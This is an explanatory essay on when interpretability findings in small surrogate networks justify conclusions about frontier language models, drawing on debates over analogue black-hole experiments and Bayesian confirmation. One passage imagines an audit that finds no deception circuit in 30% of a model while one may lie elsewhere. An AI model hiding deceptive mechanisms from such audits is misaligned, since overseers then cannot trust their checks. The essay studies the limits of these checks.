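# When findings from simplified surrogate networks license conclusions about frontier models

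## What is a surrogate network, and what is inferred from one?

A surrogate network is a simpler neural network that researchers study in place of the one they want to understand, called the target. The target is often a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Researchers use surrogates mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a trained network computes its outputs. Developers design a language model's training procedure but not the computation that training produces, and in a large model that computation involves so many interacting parts that researchers have explained only fractions of it. They can sometimes explain a small network almost completely, but it is much harder to determine how much of that explanation holds for the large one.

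### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers that the network's layers change step by step. This vector is called the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the components up to that point have added.

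Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head scores the tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current position. The other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a wider layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value, and projects the result back. Even a small language model has many connections among these parts. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 among the 144 attention heads and twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

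Suppose a text contains the letters A B C A B and the model has to predict the next one. C is a good guess, because C followed B the last time. A transformer can predict C with two attention heads. The first, a previous-token head, puts nearly all its attention on the token just before the current one, and so copies information about the first B into the vector at C's position. A later head, called an induction head, matches the second B to that information and raises the probability of C. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

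The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a small set of components and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with zero or an average and observing what the network can no longer do. If the model stops completing repeated text when the previous-token head is ablated, that head is necessary for the behaviour. If the model still completes repeated text when everything except the two heads is ablated, the circuit is sufficient.

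Many components are hard to describe this way because they have no single function. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in a network's activity that each correspond to one concept and often lie along a direction in the vector space instead of in one neuron. A leading explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so a network can store many more features with some interference between them. Toy networks show the effect clearly, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for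 large language models, partly because mixed neurons can arise even where there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

### Four kinds of surrogate

A toy network is a very small network trained on an artificial task whose structure the researcher knows because they designed it. In the example, this could be a two-layer transformer trained only on random strings with repeats. A small language model is trained on ordinary text, as larger models are, but with far less computing power. The openly available Pythia models, some of which have only 14 million parameters, are a common choice. In a weight-sparse network, training keeps most of the weights at exactly zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. A simplified copy is a surrogate fitted to imitate a particular target network. One current form replaces a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained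 to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features that are easier to interpret.

Toy networks, small language models and weight-sparse networks trained from scratch each start from their own random weights and reach their own solutions, so they are connected to the target only by a similar task, architecture or data. A simplified copy approximates the target itself, but the approximation can be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the usual test of a transcoder is whether its outputs match the original's, and that two quite different mechanisms can pass this test equally well. A match on familiar data may also break down elsewhere, a possibility that *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) examines in small transformers. Finding a previous-token head in a small language model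 therefore leaves open whether the target's own training produced one too, and finding a mechanism in a copy leaves open whether the target has it or the fitting introduced it.

### Why researchers use them

Researchers use surrogate networks partly because frontier models are expensive to train. Training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of graphics processors, according to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), and at that scale a developer may be able to train a model only once. Nobody can then retrain it from a different random start to see which of its internal parts reappear. This is easy with small models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared previous-token heads across nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, and did the analysis on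 a laptop.

Outsiders also lack access to the internals of frontier models. Most use an interface that returns only text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the Claude and GPT-5 families do not provide even those probabilities. An academic group that wants to study a model's internals has to use one with public weights, usually a smaller one, and hope that the findings carry over to frontier models.

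Surrogate networks also give researchers more control. The forum post *The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM* compares toy tasks with Mendel's peas and laboratory mice, which let scientists intervene and see causal structure that would be hard to find in more complex systems. The post acknowledges that many treatments that succeed in mice fail in people. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use the same comparison in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* but are more wary of it. Their ideal "model organism" would be open, cheap, representative of many systems and available in several separately trained versions, and they think the networks used so far meet only some of these criteria. They also worry that relying on toy models rewards methods that fail in realistic settings where safety is at stake.

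These reasons make a frontier model hard to interpret, or closed to outsiders, but whoever holds the weights can still experiment on it. They can record every activation, switch off any head and run the model again. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers edited a large language model by hand, based on an interpretation, and obtained predictable changes in its behaviour. An experimenter can check a simplified copy in the same way, by trying an intervention based on the copy on the original model and observing the effect on the original's output. A surrogate is therefore often a convenience for the company that owns the model, which can test the findings directly, but it may be the only evidence available to everyone else.

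### Internal and external validity

Drawing a conclusion about a target network from a surrogate requires an experiment that is both internally and externally valid. An experiment is internally valid if it reveals something about the system tested, and externally valid if it bears on the wider class of systems that the experimenters care about. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018), a paper in the philosophy of science, states the distinction in roughly these words. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) illustrates it with iron. Physicists measure how well iron conducts heat in the laboratory to learn about iron in the cores of planets. Careful measurement can establish the result for the laboratory sample, but applying it to a planet's core requires a further premise, usually that both are samples of the same type of substance. Two networks with different weights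 are not samples of one substance in any such obvious sense, so the premise connecting them needs another basis.

Even internal validity takes some work to establish. Trott's measure of a previous-token head is the average share of attention that a head gives, from each token, to the one before it. A high score shows where the head attends but, as Trott acknowledges, not what it contributes to the model's predictions. Establishing that requires interventions such as ablation. Methods can also produce spurious findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which the standard analysis of the day detected a dead fish's "responses" to photographs of people. The paper sets the weights of BERT, a language model, at random and finds that a simple classifier can still extract some information from it about whether film reviews are positive or negative.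 The paper's basic remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised network and check whether the trained one gives a clearly different result.

Trott's results give some evidence of external validity, but only between similar models. In all four Pythia sizes tested, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about a thousand training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text. Larger models developed it earlier and more strongly. The layer containing the heads responsible varied a good deal more. Another Pythia model would therefore probably have such a head. But the models shared their training data and much of their design, and the largest is tiny by present standards.

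König and colleagues, who call scaled-down models "proxy models", find this imbalance to be typical. Causal conclusions about a small model are usually sound because the experimenter controls its training and can repeat it. Extrapolating those conclusions to larger models is the weak point, and strengthening it requires a test at larger scale, not more experiments on small models. A behaviour that emerges only above a certain size cannot be studied in models below that size.

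Two models can agree on an answer while depending on different parts of the text, so similar outputs are not a safe substitute for such a test. Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models the same reading passages with yes-or-no questions, then deleted one sentence at a time to measure how far each deletion shifted each model's answer. For the median pair of models, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's, compared with 45% for the effects of the deletions. The higher figure is partly due to both models tending to answer correctly, and the gap narrows after adjusting for that. The researchers also compared internal signals in the models with public weights. Attention patterns were very similar across models, but they predicted almost nothing about which deletions would shift an answer.

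### A ladder of conclusions

People can draw very different conclusions about a target from the same finding in a surrogate. Here are the conclusions for the previous-token head, from weakest to strongest.

1. The mechanism is possible: a transformer can complete repeated text with the help of a previous-token head.
2. It is worth looking for: a frontier model may well have such a head, so a search makes sense.
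3. A method works where researchers already know the answer: the search tool finds the head in a network that certainly has one.
4. The mechanism is present in the target: the frontier model has a previous-token head that does this job.
5. It explains most of the target's behaviour: the head and its partner account for most of the model's success with repeated text.
6. The target contains nothing else that matters: the model has no other route to the same result.

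The field has no agreed rules for moving from weaker claims to stronger ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that there is still no general logic for getting from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes six levels for claims about features in a given representation. They range from the claim that some decoder can extract information about the feature to an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. The paper cautions that its levels mark how much evidence a claim needs and do not form a strict chain of implication. The claims inferred from surrogate networks do not form a strict chain either. For example, a tool can pass its test on a network with a built-in previous-token head even if no frontier model has one.

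One internally valid finding is enough to show that a mechanism is possible, even if it comes from a toy network. The mechanism is worth looking for only if there is some reason to expect that training will produce it again. Trott's reason is that keeping track of the preceding token is simple and helps predict the next one, which is what these language models are trained to do. Finding the mechanism in separate training runs strengthens the case.

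To test a method, researchers need a network in which they already know what the method should find. They can write the weights by hand, for instance, so that they know exactly which algorithm a tool should recover. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a testbed with known features to compare two tools for extracting them. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce what an MLP does to its input, recovered directions with an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs the activity at one point in the network, reached 0.47. This is a good reason to try the transcoder first on a large model, but whether it also does better there depends on how closely the testbed reproduces the large model's difficulties.

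The most direct evidence for a claim that something found in a surrogate is also present in the target is a search of the target. Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture made such a claim about work on attention heads when he told Quanta Magazine (2022), "The thing they found in toy models translates to the larger models." The researchers had by then looked at larger models as well, so his claim was not based on toy networks alone. He did not say how much of the larger models' behaviour the heads account for.

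Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by switching off everything outside it and comparing the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the full model. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe evidence that a circuit may approximate a model well on average across a task but poorly on individual examples. Switching off a component can also understate its importance, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss. A previous-token head that the model normally relies on may then look dispensable.

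The last conclusion is that a model lacks a particular mechanism. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no circuit for deception and reports that there is none, even though one may lie in the other 70%. Surrogates help least with this kind of conclusion. If a two-layer network has only one way to complete repeated text, that is little reason to think a frontier model, with far more heads and layers, has only one.

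## Can an experiment on one system confirm a claim about another?

A finding in a surrogate can suggest what to look for in a target. Philosophers of science disagree about whether it can also confirm a claim about the target, that is, make the claim more probable. Most of the recent debate concerns black holes, because physicists have built laboratory stand-ins for them but have no practical way to check the results on a real one.

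### Analogy and plausibility

An ordinary argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two systems and infers that a further feature of one is probably present in the other. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that meperidine made mice curl their tails into an S shape, an effect previously known only from morphine. The two drugs were also chemically similar. He reasoned that meperidine might be a narcotic in people, and it was. As Thébault argues in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), the inference was still speculative. It gave a reason to investigate further but did not confirm the conclusion.

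Other reasonable analogies have failed. Around 1870 the physicist George Stokes suggested that the lines in hydrogen's spectrum might arise like the overtones of a vibrating string, which would mean their frequencies were in simple whole-number ratios. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* recounts that a colleague found some lines in whole-number ratios, but the numbers were 20, 27 and 32, and many of the predicted lines were missing.

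The philosopher Paul Bartha concluded that arguments by analogy cannot confirm anything, however good they are. *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, 2017) summarises his reasoning. Evidence confirms a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable than background knowledge already did. The similarities in an analogy are part of that background knowledge, so pointing them out adds no evidence. On Bartha's view, a good analogy shows only that a hypothesis is plausible, with a prior probability too high to ignore. If a surrogate network has a previous-token head, for example, the analogy would show only that the mechanism is worth looking for in a frontier model.

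Mary Hesse, who wrote on the subject from the 1960s, allowed an exception for material analogies, in which two systems share relevant properties as well as a mathematical structure. In a formal analogy, they share only the mathematical structure, as when the mathematics of quantum mechanics is applied to financial transactions. Extrapolating a drug's effects from mice to people relies on a material analogy. *What's so special about black hole simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2025) lists her requirements for a material analogy. Experts must be able to recognise the similarities without first accepting the theory in question, the similarities must be causally or explanatorily relevant to the predicted feature, and no known difference can directly undermine the comparison.

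Research on spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills motor neurons, shows how much work it can take to meet these requirements. People have a gene called SMN1 and a less effective backup, SMN2, and the disease develops when SMN1 is faulty. Mice have only one gene of this kind and die as embryos without it, so no mouse develops the disease naturally. Researchers therefore delete one copy of the mouse gene and alter the other to resemble human SMN2. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* considers experiments on these mice good candidates for confirming claims about people. Biologists have separate evidence that the two species share most of their genes, and they altered the mice where a difference from people mattered.

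Two transformers are built from the same kinds of component and trained to predict text, so the analogy between them is at least partly material, not just mathematical. The difficult requirement is that they have no critical difference, because a surrogate is by design smaller or sparser than its target.

### Black holes and dumb holes

In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit heat radiation at a temperature that depends on the strength of gravity at their edge, or horizon. Nobody has detected this radiation. Thébault notes that for a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it would be about a hundred million times colder than the background radiation that fills space.

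William Unruh pointed out in 1981 that sound in a moving fluid can obey the same equation as the field in Hawking's calculation. Sound cannot escape from a region where the fluid flows inward faster than sound travels. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, meaning a mute one. If Hawking's calculation also works with sound in place of light, a dumb hole should give off faint thermal sound.

Experimenters have since looked for this effect in several media. One group used a water tank in which a current flowing over an obstacle blocked surface waves. The wave conversion at the barrier followed the predicted thermal pattern, but the experiment tested only the non-quantum part of the effect. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the quantum part in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum fluid. Over 4,600 runs, he found correlations between the gas densities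 on the two sides of the horizon. Other physicists have questioned his interpretation.

Dardashti and colleagues argued in 2017 that such a result could confirm that black holes radiate, and they set out the inference in five steps.

1. A model describes the surrogate accurately enough for the purpose, under stated conditions.
2. Another model describes the target accurately enough, under its own stated conditions.
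3. The two models have the same mathematical form throughout those conditions.
4. Researchers want to know something about the target that they cannot observe.
5. They can put the surrogate into the stated conditions and observe the corresponding phenomenon.

The conclusion is that the target shows the phenomenon too. Bartha's objection does not apply directly, because the fifth step produces new evidence. But the second and third steps are hard to establish for a target that is out of reach, so Dardashti and colleagues require experimentally grounded support from outside the two models.

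Gravity and electrostatic force, for example, both weaken with the square of distance. They share this form because space has three dimensions. In two dimensions both would weaken in proportion to distance, and in four dimensions in proportion to its cube. The rule also holds only when the particles that carry a force have no mass, so the weak nuclear force, which has massive carriers, does not follow it. A physicist who knows this has a reason to expect the two laws to keep the same form, and knows what conditions would break the similarity.

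### Robustness and universality

For black holes, the second step has a specific weakness. The wavelength of radiation stretches as it climbs away from the horizon, and close to the horizon the stretching is exponential. Radiation that reaches a distant observer at an ordinary wavelength must have started with one far shorter than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists expect the theories behind Hawking's calculation to fail at that scale and have no tested replacement. The calculation for dumb holes has a similar flaw, because it relies on sound waves shorter than the distance between molecules, which do not exist.

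Defenders of Hawking's prediction reply that the details at very short distances make no difference. Gryb, Palacios and Thébault (2019), in *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation*, divide this reply into two claims. A phenomenon is robust if it does not depend on the microscopic details of one type of system, and universal if it also occurs across different types. In interpretability, looking for a previous-token head in nine training runs of the same small model is roughly a test of robustness. Looking for one in models with different sizes, designs and training data is a test of universality, which conclusions about frontier models depend on.

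*On the Universality of the Hawking Effect*, by Unruh and Schützhold, contains the argument that both sides discuss most. It repeats Hawking's calculation but allows the ordinary relation between a wave's frequency and its wavelength to change for very short waves, as a stand-in for whatever unknown physics applies there. The thermal spectrum comes out the same to a first approximation because the horizon itself contributes the dominant term. This result requires that there be a preferred frame of reference that falls freely into the hole, that the very short waves start in their lowest energy state, and that the physics at that scale run much faster than any change in the surroundings.

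Unruh and Schützhold also found counterexamples that deviated strongly from Hawking's result but did not seem unphysical or artificial. They concluded that whether real black holes radiate is still an open question. Even where the argument works, it may cover only some properties of the phenomenon. *UV Dispersive Effects on Hawking Radiation* (2023) finds that the temperature is robust but the amount of radiation can change. Trott's results for small language models were similarly uneven. The timing of previous-token heads was more stable across model sizes than their layer was.

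### The argument in probabilities

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, put the argument into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which propositions directly affect the probability of others. It contains four propositions:

- X: physics at very short distances does not significantly affect Hawking radiation.
- M: the model of the target, the black hole, is accurate.
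- A: the model of the surrogate, the dumb hole, is accurate.
- E: experimenters observe the effect in the surrogate.

The arrows run M ← X → A → E, so the evidence E is connected to the target M only through X. A successful experiment makes A more probable, which makes X more probable, which makes M more probable. Without X, the experiment would have no bearing on the black hole, even if the two models had identical equations.

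Their Theorem 1 states that P(M|E) is greater than P(M), so that E confirms M, if four conditions hold:

- X is neither certainly true nor certainly false: 0 < P(X) < 1.
- X makes the target's model more probable: P(M|X) > P(M|not X).
- X makes the surrogate's model more probable: P(A|X) > P(A|not X).
- The evidence is more probable if the surrogate's model is accurate: P(E|A) > P(E|not A).

The proof gives the exact size of the increase, P(M|E) − P(M), as a product divided by P(E). The product is:

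P(X) × P(not X) × (P(M|X) − P(M|not X)) × (P(A|X) − P(A|not X)) × (P(E|A) − P(E|not A))

If any factor is zero, the experiment adds nothing. If X is certain, for example, P(not X) is zero, so no result from the surrogate can change the probability of X or, through it, of M. For the same reason, assumptions that everybody already accepts, such as that both networks are transformers, pass on almost no support, even when surrogate and target share them. A universality argument therefore has to make X credible without making it certain, and the stronger the argument, the less experiments can add.

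Successful experiments on further kinds of surrogate raise the probability of M, but by less and less. The total increase cannot exceed P(not X) × (P(M|X) − P(M|not X)), so the probability of M can approach P(M|X) but not pass it. Dardashti and colleagues call this saturation. In the cases they plotted, when the initial probability of X was above one half, three or four successful surrogates brought the probability of M close to the limit.

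### An example with neural networks

The 2019 analysis is about black holes, and the example here applies it to neural networks using invented numbers. Let M be the claim that a frontier model uses a previous-token head to help complete repeated text, and let A be the same claim about a small language model. Let X be the assumption that training on ordinary text tends to produce such a head for this purpose, whatever the network's size. Let E be the result that the small model stops completing repeated text when researchers ablate the head.

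Suppose P(X) is 0.6. The claim about the frontier model, M, has a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false, so P(M) starts at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The claim about the small model has a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.5 if X is false. The ablation gives the expected result with probability 0.9 if the small model works as claimed and 0.2 if it does not.

The expected result then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 if X is true, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 if X is false. Observing it raises the probability of X from 0.60 to about 0.69, and the probability of M from 0.60 to about 0.65. The gains are small because the result was fairly likely even if X is false. Adding more surrogates, each independent of the others once the truth of X is fixed, would have the following effect.

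| Independent surrogates showing the effect | Probability of X | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Without limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0.80 |

Experiments on surrogates cannot raise M above 0.8, however many are run, because the remaining doubt is whether this frontier model follows the general rule. Only evidence about the frontier model can reduce that doubt. If X had started at 0.95, M would have started at about 0.78, and the first experiment would have added less than 0.01.

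Small language models are rarely independent in the required sense. If several share their training data and most of their design, something in the data or design could produce the same head in all of them even if X is false. In the extreme case, they are so alike that the mechanism is present in all of them or in none. Further experiments then only make A more certain, and even complete certainty about A raises the probability of M to just 0.66. Two independent surrogates would raise it to 0.69. Because Trott's four sizes of Pythia share their data, they are weaker evidence than four unrelated models would be. A model with a different architecture, trained on different text by a different group, would add more evidence.

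Dardashti and colleagues also give advice on choosing surrogates. Their Theorem 3 implies that physicists will learn more about black holes from a medium whose physics they are less sure of, such as superfluid helium-3, than from a well-understood condensate. The advice is sound when researchers would expect the surrogate to behave as predicted whether or not X is true. If the small model had a 0.8 chance of containing the head even without X, instead of 0.5, the experiment would raise the probability of M only to 0.61. A network with a previous-token head written into its weights by hand would not raise that probability at all. But the advice fails when researchers are more confident in the surrogate because X makes the predicted behavior more likely. Raising P(A|X) from 0.9 to 1 makes A more probable, yet it also increases the gain in the probability of M from about 0.047 to 0.055.

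*Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* accepts the theorem but uses a coin example to question the diagram. Someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they put a coin biased towards heads into each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, they put a coin biased towards tails into each. They then take one box away. Tossing the remaining coin and getting heads is evidence about the missing coin, but only because the procedure guaranteed that their biases match. The arrows from X to both M and A assume a similar link between surrogate and target, and nobody has observed a procedure that would justify this assumption for black holes. Some critics go further and call the whole inference circular.

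### How strong are the universality arguments?

Whether the arrows belong in the diagram depends on the quality of the universality argument. Gryb and colleagues judge the arguments for Hawking radiation against Kenneth Wilson's very successful argument about phase transitions. Near certain critical points, magnets and fluids behave alike although their atoms interact quite differently. Wilson's method repeatedly averages over the finest details of a system and tracks how the strengths of its interactions change. Some shrink towards zero, so they cannot affect large-scale behaviour. Only a few properties still matter, such as the number of spatial dimensions and the system's symmetries, and all systems that share them belong to the same class.

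Gryb and colleagues identify six qualities that make this argument strong and compare it with three arguments for Hawking radiation. The first relies on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, the second on the symmetries of the horizon, and the third on modified short waves, as in Unruh and Schützhold.

| Quality | Wilson's argument | Gravity and acceleration | Horizon symmetries | Modified short waves |
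|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: range of microscopic details covered | High | Low | Moderate | Low for black holes |
| Universality: range of system types covered | High | Somewhat better | Limited | High |
| Plausibility for realistic systems | High | Low | Limited | High |
| Range of measurable quantities covered | High | Low | High | Low |
| Experimental support | High | None | None | Some |
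| Integration: robustness and universality have a consistent basis | Yes | No | No | No |

They consider integration the most important difference. In Wilson's argument, the same mathematics shows that neither the details within one magnet nor the difference between a magnet and a fluid matters. The argument from modified short waves covers many kinds of system, including dumb holes, but only because it restricts what can happen at short distances. It assumes, for example, that no wave travels faster than light and that the changes follow a smooth mathematical form. Some theories of quantum gravity would violate such assumptions.

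Trott expects previous-token heads in other language models because their job is simple and useful for prediction. This is an informal universality argument. It applies to many models, but it does not prove mathematically that size is irrelevant, whereas Wilson's method does prove this for the details of atomic interactions.

Nappo and Cangiotti are sceptical of universality arguments for a different reason. They think a variety of successful dumb holes is weak evidence in itself, since it only counts instances that are all known to differ from black holes. In their view, a dumb hole is valuable if it reproduces the problem that makes Hawking's prediction doubtful, which is that the theory breaks down at short distances. Physicists know how fluids behave at the scale of atoms, so they can check whether the breakdown destroys the effect. For networks, this is a reason to prefer a surrogate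 that has the suspected source of trouble, such as heavy superposition or many redundant heads, over another clean example.

### Where the probabilities come from

Even a correct diagram needs numbers. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2026) compares the framework with how gravitational-wave physicists handle prior probabilities. When detectors first recorded waves from merging black holes, physicists knew little about such mergers, so they chose priors that reflected their ignorance and tested how much their conclusions changed with other priors. As observations accumulated, they could replace the original priors with ones based on the whole catalogue of mergers. For an event detected in 2017, this lowered the estimated mass of one black hole from 45 to 38 times that of the Sun and removed the apparent evidence that the black holes had a net spin along their orbital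 axis.

Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude from this practice that a rise in probability is necessary for confirmation but not sufficient. If the rise depends heavily on priors that nobody has good reason to trust, physicists treat it as a prompt to collect more data. The result for dumb holes depends on such priors, namely P(X) and above all the difference between P(M|X) and P(M|not X), which Dardashti and colleagues support only with theoretical arguments. The neural network example is just as sensitive. If the frontier model's chance of using a previous-token head without X were 0.7 instead of 0.3, the same successful ablation would raise P(M) by about 0.01 instead of 0.05.

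Linnemann and Wüthrich argue that better grounds for the priors would not rescue the inference. Speculative theory does not justify enough confidence in them, and if they rest on a well-tested theory that implies that black holes radiate, then M is already almost certain and the dumb hole adds nothing. The philosopher Grace Field has proposed a third option, in which experiments support the universality argument without revealing the full microscopic theory. Linnemann and Wüthrich reply that nobody has yet found such an argument for black holes.

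The dilemma is less severe for neural networks. Nobody can observe a black hole's radiation, but researchers can open many pairs of small and large models and count how often a mechanism found in the small one does the same job in the large one. Like the catalogue of mergers for gravitational waves, that record would let researchers estimate the prior P(M|X) from experience, without a complete theory of how training works. However, outsiders could compile it only from models with public weights, and applying it to a closed frontier model would assume that the model belongs to the same population.

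## Does the inference assume what it sets out to show?

Some critics of the dumb-hole argument say it assumes its conclusion by treating a black hole as the same kind of system as its laboratory stand-ins, so the experiments cannot support that conclusion. Biologists face a similar problem when they choose an animal to stand in for people, and they have a partial solution.

### The circularity objection

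In *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich accept, for the sake of argument, that Steinhauer detected the quantum effect in his condensate. They also accept that the models of the condensate and the black hole have the same mathematical form. They object to the step in Dardashti and colleagues' scheme that assumes the model of the target is accurate.

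1. To carry the result over from a dumb hole to a black hole, one must assume that the standard model of black holes describes real ones accurately.
2. That model, with its assumptions about very short waves, implies that black holes radiate.
3. Anyone who makes the assumption has therefore already accepted that black holes radiate.
4. Experiments on dumb holes cannot test the assumption, because they involve no black hole.
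5. The experiments therefore add no support for the claim that black holes radiate.

The objection would be weaker if physicists had good independent evidence for the model, which applies quantum theory to a fixed, curved spacetime, but Crowther and colleagues find little. Light bends around massive bodies as the model implies, but many other theories could imply the same. The model helps to predict the pattern of slight density variations in the early universe, and observations match the prediction. However, that prediction also relies on inflation, a disputed theory of the universe's first moments, and a rival theory makes the same currently measurable predictions without using the model. The model of the surrogate is much better supported, because physicists have tested the theories of fluids and condensates on systems just like those in the laboratory.

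Crowther and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that anything our current theory of black holes describes accurately will radiate from the claim that actual black holes radiate. Experiments on dumb holes can support the first claim, but they cannot show that real black holes fit the theory. Similarly, ablating heads in small models might support the claim that any transformer that learns as small ones do will use a previous-token head to complete repeated text, but it would not show that a particular frontier model learns that way.

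On this view, the obstacle is lack of access to the target, not the difference in material. A pendulum and a coil-and-capacitor circuit have very different parts, but the same equation describes how both oscillate. A physicist can learn about resonance in one by experimenting on the other, because physicists have checked that both obey the equation. If astronomers could check the model on black holes, Crowther and colleagues would accept experiments on dumb holes as a way to learn about them.

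The Bayesian version of the argument assumes less, requiring only that the universality assumption make the model of the black hole more probable. Crowther and colleagues reply that anyone who accepts this link has already assumed that black holes probably belong in the same class as dumb holes. They imagine someone who observes thousands of conscious humans and, with each one, grows more confident that the population of China, taken as a single system, is conscious. A functionalist, who thinks that anything with the right organisation is conscious, might find this reasonable, but a dualist would say that observing humans is irrelevant to whether that system is conscious.

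The Bayesian framework can accommodate the dualist's complaint. A dualist expects humans to be conscious whether or not functionalism is true, so observing that they are does not favour functionalism, and the theorem's conditions for confirmation are not met. The example shows why the diagram must be drawn carefully, but it does not show that every such diagram is circular.

### Does the objection prove too much?

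Peter Evans and Karim Thébault reply in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* that the charge of circularity, taken literally, would rule out all learning from evidence. An argument begs the question if its conclusion is among its premises. An inductive argument cannot do this, because its conclusion by definition goes beyond its premises. The Bayesian argument assumes that black holes might radiate, but any use of evidence assumes that the hypothesis might be true. If someone gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, no observation can raise that probability.

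Evans and Thébault think the critics' real worry is rule circularity, which means using a form of inference to show that the same form is reliable. Their remedy is "inductive triangulation", in which researchers support a doubtful form of inference with a different form that the critic already accepts. For example, researchers could find an effect in one system, predict it in a second system of a different type, and test the prediction. Repeated successes would give ordinary inductive grounds for trusting inferences between types.

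Evans and Thébault's main example of learning about an inaccessible target is the core of a star. Light from the core does not reach us directly, but physicists worked out which nuclear reactions take place there by combining accelerator experiments with measurements of stars' brightness, temperature and composition. They later detected neutrinos, particles that escape from the Sun's core almost unhindered. The first counts disagreed with the theory, and the two matched only after physicists allowed for neutrinos changing type. Evans and Thébault consider the theory well supported before the neutrino experiments and established after them.

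Nappo and Cangiotti use Galileo to make a similar point. He inferred that the Moon has mountains because wavy lines on its surface resembled the shadows of mountains on Earth. His inference depended on light travelling in straight lines on the Moon, which nobody had properly confirmed. If evidence were worthless whenever it relied on an unconfirmed assumption about the target, the resemblance would have given Galileo no support.

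These examples defeat the claim that an untested assumption about the target always blocks confirmation. They do less to support inferences from dumb holes to black holes, because in both examples researchers also had relevant observations of the target. Galileo could see the Moon's surface, and astronomers could measure starlight before anyone detected a neutrino. Evans and Thébault point out that astronomers can study black holes through the orbits of nearby stars, but those orbits reveal a black hole's mass, not whether it radiates. A critic can therefore accept induction and still doubt that dumb holes tell us much about whether black holes radiate. Evans and Thébault concede that no number of successful dumb hole experiments could make the radiation "well supported" for anyone who gives the universality arguments a low probability.

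They also argue that if it is reasonable to infer from accessible systems to inaccessible ones, and from one type of system to another, it must be reasonable to do both at once. This doesn't seem to follow, because the evidence for inferences between types comes only from systems that researchers could check, and whatever makes a target inaccessible may also make it different. For example, companies keep the weights of frontier models private partly because the models are valuable, and much of that value comes from the scale and training that set them apart from open models.

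### What has to be known about the target

Field (2021), in *Putting theory in its place*, asks when a universality argument can succeed, and distinguishes the argument's strength from its relevance to a given domain. For the argument to be significantly relevant, researchers must know enough about the structure of the domain's microscopic physics, be able to test its large-scale behaviour, or both. Physicists meet both conditions for magnets and fluids but neither for black hole radiation. Field's conditions are more useful than a general charge of circularity because they identify which knowledge or test is missing and imply that a surrogate can be informative before its target is fully understood.

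Some targets are accessible only under certain conditions. Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault discuss an example in *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction*. The Bose-Hubbard model describes particles that hop between neighbouring sites on a lattice and repel each other when they share a site. If hopping dominates, the particles spread out and form a superfluid. If repulsion dominates, they stay in place and form an insulator. Experimenters can adjust both effects in a lattice of cold rubidium atoms held by lasers. They have also seen similar transitions in helium inside porous glass and in arrays of tiny superconductors. Once they have checked that the model fits one of these other systems under conditions they can measure, they can use the rubidium atoms to study conditions in which that system is hard to measure.

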